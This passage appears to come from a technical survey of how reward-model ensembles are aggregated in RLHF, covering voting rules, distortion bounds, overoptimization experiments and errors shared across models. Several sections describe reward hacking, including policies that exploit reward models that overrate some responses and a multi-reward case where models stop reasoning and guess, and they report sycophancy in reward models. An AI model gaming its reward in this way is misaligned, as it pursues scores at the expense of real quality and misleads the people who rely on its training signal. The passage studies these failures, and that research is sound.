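The new method gained 14.6 points over ordinary GRPO while producing shorter answers. The ability to represent cycles probably explains little of that gain. The same preference model made the two self-play methods slightly worse, and a single plane, which can already represent a cycle, reached only 44.2%. Most of the improvement came with the second and third planes. Normalising all planes together instead of separately lowered performance by about 4 points, and switching off the reweighting mechanism lowered it by 3.7 points after three epochs and 8.7 after five.

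### How much average quality can a vote lose?

A member that slightly prefers C to A has the same vote as one that strongly prefers A to C. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They assume that each user's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and that the user prefers x to y with probability

σ(η × (u(x) − u(y))).

The constant η measures how closely choices follow utilities. With η at 1, the formula is ordinary Bradley-Terry, and with η at 5, a response worth a full point more wins more than 99% of the time. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the rule picks. It is taken in the worst case over all possible populations, so a distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

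For a maximal lottery, the distortion is

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. For Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the square of this expression. They also prove that Borda's worst case grows at least as fast as η.

| η | Maximal lottery | Borda count, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

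More reliable choices make the bound worse because noise makes the vote shares partly reflect how strong the preferences are. When η is small, a slight preference gives a nearly even vote and a strong one gives a lopsided vote, but when η is large, both give lopsided votes.

The proof for the lottery uses one inequality. For any user, the probability that x beats y minus the probability that it loses is at most 2η(L × u(x) − ℓ × u(y)), where L is 1/4, the slope of σ at zero, and ℓ is (σ(η) − 1/2)/η, its average slope between 0 and η. Let x be drawn from the lottery and y be the response with the highest average utility, and average over users. The lottery doesn't lose to any response, so the average difference in probabilities is at least zero. L times the lottery's average utility is therefore at least ℓ times the best possible average, which gives the distortion formula L/ℓ. Borda count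 guarantees a good result only against the average comparison response, not the best one, so its proof applies the inequality twice, which squares the factor.

No rule can improve on the lottery's bound if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose η is 5 and there are many responses. A fifth of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The rest give the special response 0 and the others 0.1. Every pairwise vote is then almost exactly even. The special response has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but the votes don't identify it, so a rule can do little better than guess.

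The gap between the methods widens when the policy has to stay close to its starting point, because the worst-case distortion of standard reward training can then grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, in which most comparisons involve one that the starting policy almost never generates. The fitted rewards for the other two mainly reflect how each does against this rare response. They can therefore rank the two badly wrong, even though these are the only responses the policy can realistically produce. Nash learning keeps its bound of about η/2 because its opponent has the same KL limit as the policy.

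These guarantees are weak when applied to a reward ensemble. If a reward model always votes for its higher-scoring response, its η is infinite, and so is the bound. The developer could instead use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each score gap into a fractional vote. But the scores in the example table run from 1 to 18, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 makes η 17 and the bound 8.5, which is still too weak to be of much use.

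The ensemble also differs from a human population because its members output scores. Gölz and colleagues study the loss when nobody can observe the intensity of preferences. A developer who counts the reward models' votes is choosing to ignore intensity, which makes sense only when the gaps between scores can't be trusted.

### Near-duplicates and shifting groups

Near-duplicates affect maximal lotteries less than Borda count, but they can still change the result. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding a copy that does no better than the original against any opponent leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged. Adding A′, the rewording that every member ranks just below A, therefore has no effect here, though it made A win the Borda count.

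A copy that does slightly better against even one opponent can change the result. Suppose the three members score a rewording of A at 9.9, 2.9 and 5.1. M3 now ranks the rewording above C, so the rewording beats both B and C by 2 to 1, and it loses to the original A by 2 to 1. The lottery now gives A, the rewording and C one third each and B nothing, so the two versions of A together get two thirds of the probability. Here M3 had to score the rewording more than a point higher than A, but if it had scored A and C almost equally, a tiny difference would have been enough. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that approximate copies can affect the lottery however close they are to the original.

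The lottery's probabilities can also jump when the mix of voters changes slightly. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three language models and two groups of users. Most English speakers prefer the first model to both others and the second to the third. Most Spanish speakers agree, except that they prefer the third model to the first, so their majorities form a cycle. Every majority in both groups has the same lead. If 49% of users are English speakers, the maximal lottery gives the first and third models about half the probability each, but at 51% it gives the first model all of it.

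Their remedy, the robust lottery, maximises the worst average lead across all plausible mixes of the groups. On votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, the ordinary lottery chose Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. After they split the votes by language, the robust lottery spread its probability over four models and had a much better win rate in its worst language group. However, the method discards information about group sizes. If the three rankings in the eleven-member ensemble are the groups and any mix is plausible, it gives A, B and C one third each, whether five members hold a ranking or two.

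If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, they may not need one lottery for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that can use a different lottery for each combination of groups, even when the groups overlap. The policy learns from one comparison per user and achieves the η/2 bound within every group at once. For a group whose members share a favourite response, the distortion approaches 1 if the KL limit allows the policy to produce that response every time.

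One test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with simulated votes that always followed the ratings. In the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.28 with a single Nash lottery for everyone, 1.12 when every coffee was equally likely, and 1.08 with the group-based policy. The single lottery raised the average rating over the whole population but served some groups worse than a random choice would have. A second test used answers that a language model had rated while playing different personas. There, the figures were 1.36 with the single lottery, 1.74 with equal chances, and 1.07 with the group-based policy.

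An ensemble whose members represent known groups could use the same approach. Each member's ranking is consistent, so a policy that gives A to M1's group, B to M2's group and C to M3's group has no cycle to resolve. This approach would still fail on the full example table, where M1 ranks D first and M2 and M3 rank E first.

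## Experiments that optimized against reward ensembles

Researchers have tested only a few of these rules by searching or training against them. Most of the tests follow the method of Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no noise.

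For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula d(a − b log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The formula peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero when log d = a/b, where d is e times its value at the peak. The whole gain is therefore lost at about 7.4 (e²) times the KL divergence of the best policy, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

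Larger proxies and more data both raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't overoptimize sooner. The KL penalty didn't help. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings, and the penalty did help in later experiments with ensembles.

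### Synthetic labels with added noise

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with ensembles of five reward models, using Pythia, a family of open language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. All five members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network and saw the same labels, a quarter of which Coste and colleagues had flipped. The random seed changed only the order of the data and the initial weights of the output layer.

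The experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples. Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models finished with gold scores about 30% higher than the average single reward model on clean labels, and about 75% higher on noisy ones. On the noisy labels, averaging the members' rewards still led to overoptimization, while taking their minimum or penalizing their variance did not.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance, and the result held in one experiment extended from 3,000 to 10,000 training steps. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a β of 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

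The members' disagreement suggests why pessimism helped. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty at λ = 0.1. The policy that optimized the mean was probably drifting towards responses like D, which one member overrates.

Coste and colleagues also used the gold model to compare each final policy with policies optimized against the individual ensemble members. The table gives the win rates for noisy labels, with λ = 0.5 for the variance penalty.

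| Method | Size of members | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44 million | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

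In best-of-n, the choice of rule mattered less than the overoptimization result suggests. With 44-million-parameter members, the mean overoptimized, but its win rate was only half a point below the minimum's, possibly because a win rate counts each prompt once, however bad the losing response is. A few terrible responses can therefore lower the average gold score without changing the win rate much. The rules differed more in reinforcement learning, where the pessimistic ones beat the mean by 2 to 8 points. That comparison isn't at equal KL penalties, though, because Coste and colleagues used the best penalty for each rule, and with 44-million-parameter members the mean's was ten times as large.

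Ensembles of four and five members did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. Most reasonable values of λ gave similar final scores, although a small change in λ changes the winner in the example table. Over many prompts, such changes may cancel out or mostly swap responses of similar quality.

### Human labels and different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human labels for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue helpfully, and summarising news without adding false claims. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from the 25 reward models for each task and model size. Each member of a pretraining ensemble came from a separately pretrained network, while the members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

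The experiments compared the mean and the minimum with two other rules, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. In the example table, the median picks B from the cycle, with a score of 7 against 5 for C and 4 for A. D's median is only 2, no matter how high M1 scores it. The mean minus one standard deviation picks C, as the minimum does. The four rules choose three different winners from the same cycle.

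They performed much more alike in the experiments. The next table shows how often the best of n responses beat a response from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model trained on the same human labels. It covers the largest ensemble members, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogue.

| Task and ensemble | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
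| Reddit summaries, pretraining | 90.0% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Reddit summaries, fine-tuning | 87.3% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Dialogue, pretraining | 81.6% | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, fine-tuning | 80.5% | 79.0% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

Every ensemble beat the single reward models, which averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on dialogue. The mean came first in all four rows. Having separately pretrained members mattered more than the choice of rule on summaries, but less on dialogue. There, the mean of a fine-tuning ensemble beat the other three rules applied to a pretraining ensemble, even though a pretraining ensemble takes far more compute to build.

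With the smallest reward models on summaries, pessimism did slightly better than averaging. Subtracting the standard deviation gave a pretraining ensemble 73.1%, compared with 72.1% for the mean. With the smallest models on dialogue, the minimum of a fine-tuning ensemble scored 72.5%, slightly below the average single model at 72.7%. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior to the other rules overall.

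Separate pretraining helps because the reward models then share fewer errors. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average sample. That gain was 89% as large when scored by reward models that shared its pretrained network, but only 76% as large when scored by those with different pretraining. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble therefore tend to overestimate the same summaries. Disagreement also grew with the number of candidates. Two of these reward models with different pretraining picked the same summary 78% of the time from two candidates but only 26% of the time from 64.

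Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further. Eisenstein and colleagues trained the policy at each value of β until it had roughly stopped changing. The table shows the average score that the larger reward model gave to Reddit summaries. A smaller β means more optimization pressure.

| Reward used in training | Size of members | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 220 million | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
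| Mean of fine-tuning ensemble | 220 million | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Mean of pretraining ensemble | 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Single model | 770 million | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Mean of fine-tuning ensemble | 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Mean of pretraining ensemble | 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With the smallest members, weakening the penalty to β = 0.01 made every policy worse, including the one trained on the pretraining ensemble. With 770-million-parameter members, only the policy trained on the pretraining ensemble still improved under the weaker penalty. The combination rule made little difference for the largest pretraining ensembles at β = 0.01, where the mean scored 2.37, the mean minus the standard deviation 2.40 and the median 2.43.

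On dialogue at β = 0.025, pessimism (subtracting the standard deviation) raised the score of the smallest fine-tuning ensemble from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered that of the small pretraining ensemble from 1.22 to 0.64. Eisenstein and colleagues give no error ranges for these runs, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

The reward models' agreement about the policy's responses fell most when the KL penalty was weak, and models with different pretraining agreed less than models with the same pretraining.

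### Habits that every member rewarded

The members of the pretraining ensemble disagreed more overall but still shared some flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked several features of the responses while training policies on the ensemble's mean and on each member separately.

In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and three of its members. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and annotators preferred them no more often than they rejected them. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the original post. The human data contained a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, and training greatly exaggerated both.

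News summaries, by contrast, became shorter and left out numbers, because a vague summary has fewer claims that could be false. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these summaries, which may explain why ensembles helped little on this task and why pretraining the members separately made almost no difference.

### Why the studies disagree about pessimism

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles only reduce it, and that pessimistic scoring rarely works better than averaging the rewards.

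The kind of noise is part of the explanation. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the flips were unrelated to a response's length or format. They made each ensemble member less reliable without giving the members a shared bias. Pessimism is well suited to such errors because a response that one member overrates usually gets a lower score from another. Real annotators have consistent preferences, such as a slight liking for longer summaries. If every member learns that preference and extends it too far, as with E in the example table, neither taking the minimum nor penalizing disagreement corrects the error much.

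The two best-of-n experiments also drew very different numbers of samples. If the policy writes D once in a thousand samples, best-of-64 finds it about 6% of the time, while best-of-12,500 almost always does. The mean therefore has few chances to fail with only 64 samples. Sample count can't be the whole explanation, because the mean also held up well in Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs.

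Most importantly, the studies measured answer quality differently. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to write the labels and to judge the results, so their experiment can't detect a flaw that the gold model rewards. Their sample answers illustrate the problem. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model rambled and repeated itself. The policy trained with the variance penalty wrote a tidier answer, but it placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Coste and colleagues cite the pessimistic policies' answers as examples of strong results.

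The larger reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues used as a judge had a similar weakness, since it was trained on the same human labels as the ensemble. They therefore also compared the outputs using PaLM-2, a language model that wasn't trained on those labels. Its judgments still favored the ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, so the larger reward model had been overrating the policies.

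### Later comparisons of rules

In a 2026 experiment, Afrin and Shihab used maths problems with known answers, so they did not need a learned judge. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models scored them. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of choosing a solution on 120 problems.

| Rule | Problems with a correct solution chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
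| CARE, which models influences the judges share | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights chosen to reduce the combined error | 13 |

The minimum picked a correct solution to one more problem than the mean did, so the test gives no reason to prefer either. A perfect selector would have found a correct solution to 44 problems, so all six rules missed most of the available gain. The language model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, and a stronger one might have revealed clearer differences between the rules. Going from one reward model to five did clearly reduce how much the score overstated the quality of the chosen solution, averaged over the possible choices of members.

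The mean can fail much worse when the rewards measure different things. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with one reward for correctness and another for a property such as brevity. When they added the rewards, many policies stopped working through the problem. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one model trained this way replied 1 instead of the correct answer, 4.

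Their explanation involves two kinds of answer. Suppose a short guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time, for an average total reward of 1.1. A careful solution is correct 91% of the time but both short and correct only 10% of the time, for an average total of 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of GRPO, the policy ends up producing only guesses, even if it initially writes careful solutions nine times as often as guesses.

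The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. It doesn't cover the minimum, which gives a reward only when both succeed. In this example, the minimum gives the guess and the careful solution the same average reward of 0.1, so it removes the incentive to guess but doesn't create one to be careful.

Normalising the rewards separately, or using one as a constraint, led to similar failures. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Li and colleagues instead reward brevity only when the answer is correct. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 58% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22% for the plain sum. Its responses were 44% shorter than with the correctness reward alone. The result applies most directly to ensembles that combine separate goals. If all the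 members estimate the same quality, a developer has no obvious reason to make one a condition for the rest.

Other recent work gives less evidence about which rule to use when optimizing against an ensemble. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a system for ranking lists of items that was trained on an ensemble mean with a disagreement penalty. Its experiments compare the whole ensemble method with a single reward model, so they don't show whether the penalty itself helped. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n with one reward model, partly because training several takes too many resources.

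### Measuring uncertainty without optimizing

A disagreement penalty works only if disagreement is a good indicator of error. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and Bayesian approximations. Each method gives a response a range of plausible scores. If the ranges for two responses don't overlap, the method is counted as confident about which is better. The comparison favors methods that are often confident when right and rarely confident when wrong. It also checks whether the predicted preference probabilities match the observed ones.

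The reward model's size and starting point mattered most. Many earlier studies built their reward models from general-purpose language models, but the results suggest that starting from a model already tuned to score responses would have worked better. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the choice of ensemble members can matter more than the rule for combining them.

The example table shows why such tests can't replace optimization experiments. If each range extends one standard deviation either side of the mean, the ranges for A, B and C all overlap, so the method correctly treats every pair in the cycle as uncertain. The only pair in the table whose ranges don't overlap is E and C, and the method wrongly ranks E above C. Ordinary test comparisons contain few responses like E because finding them takes a long search. *RewardUQ* measures accuracy and calibration on preference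 data and doesn't train any policies against the resulting scores, so a method could do well in its ranking and still fail when a policy is optimized against it.

### Does conservative training make later reward hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can backfire. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, using three values of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each policy with reinforcement learning on the mean score of three reward models, while checking its accuracy on school maths problems.

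They measured damage as the growth of the reward minus the growth of accuracy, summed over the steps where the difference was positive. Damage rose from 31 at the lowest β to 43 at the middle one and 146 at the highest. They conclude that conservative training before reinforcement learning makes the policy exploit the reward models more.

The experiment doesn't test pessimistic aggregation, because all three runs used the mean. "Conservative" here refers only to how close the policy stayed to its starting point during DPO. The KL penalty in the later stage was also proportional to β, so any difference between the runs could come from either stage.

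The measure of damage is also unreliable. The gap was negative most of the time, which by definition means that accuracy grew faster than the reward, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret a negative gap as the reward overestimating performance. At the lowest β, the gap reached about minus three million. They divide accuracy by its starting value plus a tiny constant, so a figure that large probably means the first measured accuracy was zero. The total counts negative gaps as zero, so it omits most of what happened in that run.

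There are also problems with their proposed explanation, which is that a higher β makes the policy's output less varied and so pushes it towards responses unlike the reward models' training data. Variety was almost identical in the three policies before reinforcement learning, and the responses at the highest β were the closest to the training data. Their own proof implies that a higher β makes the output more varied. The ensemble members did disagree more at higher β, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 against 1.80, but three runs would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. A cautious first stage may still make later exploitation worse, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

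### Cycles, Borda count and regret

None of these experiments reports separate results for prompts where the members' majority ranking forms a cycle, so their averages could hide a large effect on those prompts. If 5% of prompts had a cycle among the top responses, and choosing the right rule raised the win rate on those prompts by 20 points, the overall win rate would rise by only one point. Differences of that size appear throughout the results above, and they could just as easily come from prompts without a cycle.

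The experiments also cover only a narrow set of rules, mainly the mean, the median, the minimum and penalties for disagreement. No published study appears to have optimized a policy against Borda scores or minimax regret computed across an ensemble of reward models. In the closest test of regret, described earlier, Wang and colleagues built the uncertainty around a single reward model.

Borda count has been used in best-of-n with voters other than reward models. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model produce several ranked lists of possible answers to a question, then adds up the Borda points. The voters are samples from the answering model, so the method doesn't optimize against a reward model. *VisConf* (2026) ranks a vision-language model's attempts by a quality score and gives higher-ranked attempts more weight when they vote on the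 final answer. It uses only one ranking, so no majority cycle can arise. Changing how steeply the weight falls with rank moved average accuracy only between 55.0% and 55.2%.

The missing comparison would need little new work. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with both the ensemble and the gold model, which took about 700 A100 GPU hours. With scores like these, a researcher could find the response each rule picks, check whether those responses form a majority cycle, and compare their gold scores on the cyclic prompts alone. Adding Borda count and minimax regret would take almost no extra computation because they need only the members' existing scores. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained networks, so someone could repeat the test with more varied members and human labels.

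## Errors that all the reward models share

When all five responses are available, E wins under almost every rule described so far, including the mean, the minimum, minimax regret, Borda count and pairwise majority, but a large enough variance penalty picks C instead. M1 ranks D above E, but all three members rank E above A, B and C, so any rule that respects unanimous preferences must too.

A cycle at least shows the developer that the reward models disagree, but E gives no such sign. Its scores vary less than A's or B's, so if a developer sent the most disputed responses to human reviewers, they would check A and B before E.

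### Splitting each error into two parts

Afrin and Shihab treat each score as the response's true quality plus an error, and split the error into a part that all the reward models share and a part specific to each model. Suppose responses D and E each have a true quality of 2.

| Response | Errors of M1, M2 and M3 | Shared part | Individual parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 16, 0, −1 | 5 | 11, −5, −6 |
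| E | 10, 7, 6 | 7.67 | 2.33, −0.67, −1.67 |

The shared part is the average of the models' errors. The individual parts add up to zero, so averaging the scores leaves only the shared part. Disagreement between the models depends only on the individual parts. By this definition, even D has a shared part, although only M1 overrates D. Adding models that score D accurately would shrink that shared part, but adding models that also overrate E would not help with E.

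Now consider many responses. If each of J members has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

The same number of independent members would have a variance of σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members, a figure known as its effective size. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7. A hundred such members count as 1.98, and no number of them can reach 2.

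If J reward models score on the same scale with the same zero point, their expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, where σ² is each model's error variance and ρ is the correlation between any two models' errors. The rest of σ² is the error variance of their average score. With five models and ρ = 0.5, the average has 60% of σ² and disagreement accounts for 40%. With ρ = 0.9, the figures are 92% and 8%. So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members agree more has the less accurate average.

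### What a long search can exploit

Best-of-K sampling looks for high scores, so it tends to select responses with large positive errors. Afrin and Shihab bound how far the averaged score of the selected response exceeds its true quality. Leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt, which doesn't affect the choice, the expected excess is at most

√(2v log K),

where v describes the spread of the averaged error. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the K candidates, is at most twice this.

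The proof assumes that the averaged error z satisfies

average of e^(λz) ≤ e^(λ²v/2) for every λ,

which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive λ, the expected largest error among K candidates is then at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing the λ that makes this smallest gives the bound. The candidates' errors don't have to be independent of one another.

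For five members with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, v is 0.6 if the errors are normal. The bound is then 1.8 for 16 samples, 2.9 for 1,000 and 3.4 for 12,500. If the members were independent, the bound for 1,000 samples would be 1.7.

A response like E breaks the assumption behind these numbers. Suppose E makes up one in a thousand samples, its averaged error is 7.67, and every other response has no error. The variance of the averaged error is only 0.059, which would give a bound of 0.9 for 1,000 samples. But the search finds E 63% of the time, so the expected excess is about 4.8. To satisfy the assumption, v has to be about 4.2, or 72 times the variance. The bound then becomes 7.7, which is no better than assuming that the search always finds E. Afrin and Shihab likewise warn that a bound based on the measured variance can be far too optimistic when large errors are more common than the assumption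 allows.

The bound also covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the average and spread of the errors stay the same regardless of what the search has seen. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this condition because it moves the policy towards responses that the reward models overrate.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

E's scores of 12, 9 and 8 could come from a true quality of 2 with errors of 10, 7 and 6, or equally from a true quality of 9.67 with errors of 2.33, −0.67 and −1.67.

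Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this. If h is any function that averages zero over the candidate responses, adding h(y) to the true quality of each response y and subtracting it from every reward model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Anything computed from the scores also stays the same, including the disagreement and the number of cycles. Adding a fourth reward model doesn't help, because the same argument applies to its scores. To separate true quality from shared error, the developer needs either an assumption about how the errors arise or an outside measure of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor.

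Using a single imperfect anchor makes the members' shared error look larger than it is. To estimate the members' errors, the developer subtracts the anchor's score from each member's score. Any noise in the anchor enters all the estimates equally, so it looks like a shared error. If the noise has variance τ², the estimated variance of the averaged error is too high by τ².

Two anchors can correct this. The developer measures the averaged error against each anchor and uses the covariance between the two sets of measurements to estimate the error's variance. The anchors' noise does not bias the estimate if their errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors. In a simulation with four members and a true variance of 0.625, one anchor with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two anchors with that noise variance gave 0.623.

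The independence condition is hard to meet. If both anchors overrate the same responses as the members do, and by the same amount, the shared error disappears from the estimate. The method also measures only the size of shared errors across many responses, so someone still has to check E itself to find out that it is bad.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test for which none of the 37 language models in the study chose the answer in the key. In some cases where nearly all the models chose the same answer, the error was in the test.

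### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective size of ensembles of reward models built on DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral, using a Llama-based reward model as the anchor. Ensembles of four models, two of them built on DeBERTa, were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. The true figure could be higher or lower, because noise in the anchor makes the models' errors look more correlated than they are, while errors the anchor shares with the models make them look less correlated.

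The next table compares one reward model with an ensemble of four when each picked the best of 32 responses.

| Model that wrote the responses | Excess of score over quality, one member | Four members | Loss of quality, one member | Four members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

The excess in the ensemble's scores fell by 33% and 46%, but the loss of quality in its choices fell by only 10% and 16%. On the maths problems described earlier, where an answer key replaced the anchor, increasing the ensemble from one member to five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points.

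Good anchors also proved hard to find when Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama-based and a Mistral-based reward model. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders. The two-anchor correction has therefore worked only in simulation. Afrin and Shihab also derived a version of the search bound that doesn't assume near-normal errors, but with 80 pairs of responses it was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

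### How much do different model families have in common?

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from language models that answer questions or act as judges, not from scalar reward models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

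Panels of LLM judges show the same pattern. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. Its main panel used five open-weight models with two prompts each, and it also tested frontier models from several companies. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on tasks like Kohli's.

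| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven families, sentence task | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Large panel, sentence tasks | 32 | – | 2.0 to 2.2 |

Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct judgment than it appeared. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Model family was also a poor guide to independence. The error correlation between judges from the same family was only 0.05 higher than between judges from different families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different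 families.

Effective size uses only correlations between pairs of members. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that these correlations can't determine how often all the members fail together. Suppose three members are each wrong on half of all questions. If either none or exactly two of them are wrong on each question, with the four possible patterns equally likely, they never all fail together. If either one or all three are wrong, again with equally likely patterns, they all fail on a quarter of the questions. The correlation between any two members is zero in both cases. Chen tested 67 models on competition maths problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

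Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between votes can fall even as shared errors increase. They reversed the correct labels on up to 20% of the pairs, choosing pairs where judges biased by response order already favored the answer that the reversal would make wrong. At 20%, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0, yet about a fifth of the majority decisions with the strongest support were now wrong.

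### Which errors reward models share

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for specific biases. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer expressed with doubt. All five were also sycophantic: on questions they could otherwise answer correctly, they favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time when the user had suggested it. No rule for combining these five models could be expected to remove such biases.

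Length bias differed between models. An older DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while several newer models penalised them, probably because their developers had overcorrected. Averaging models with opposite biases can cancel part of the error. Fein and colleagues also reduced the biases about length and doubt by removing a single direction from each model's internal representation, but this didn't work well for sycophancy. Three of the five models came from the same developer and training pipeline, so a more varied group might share fewer errors.

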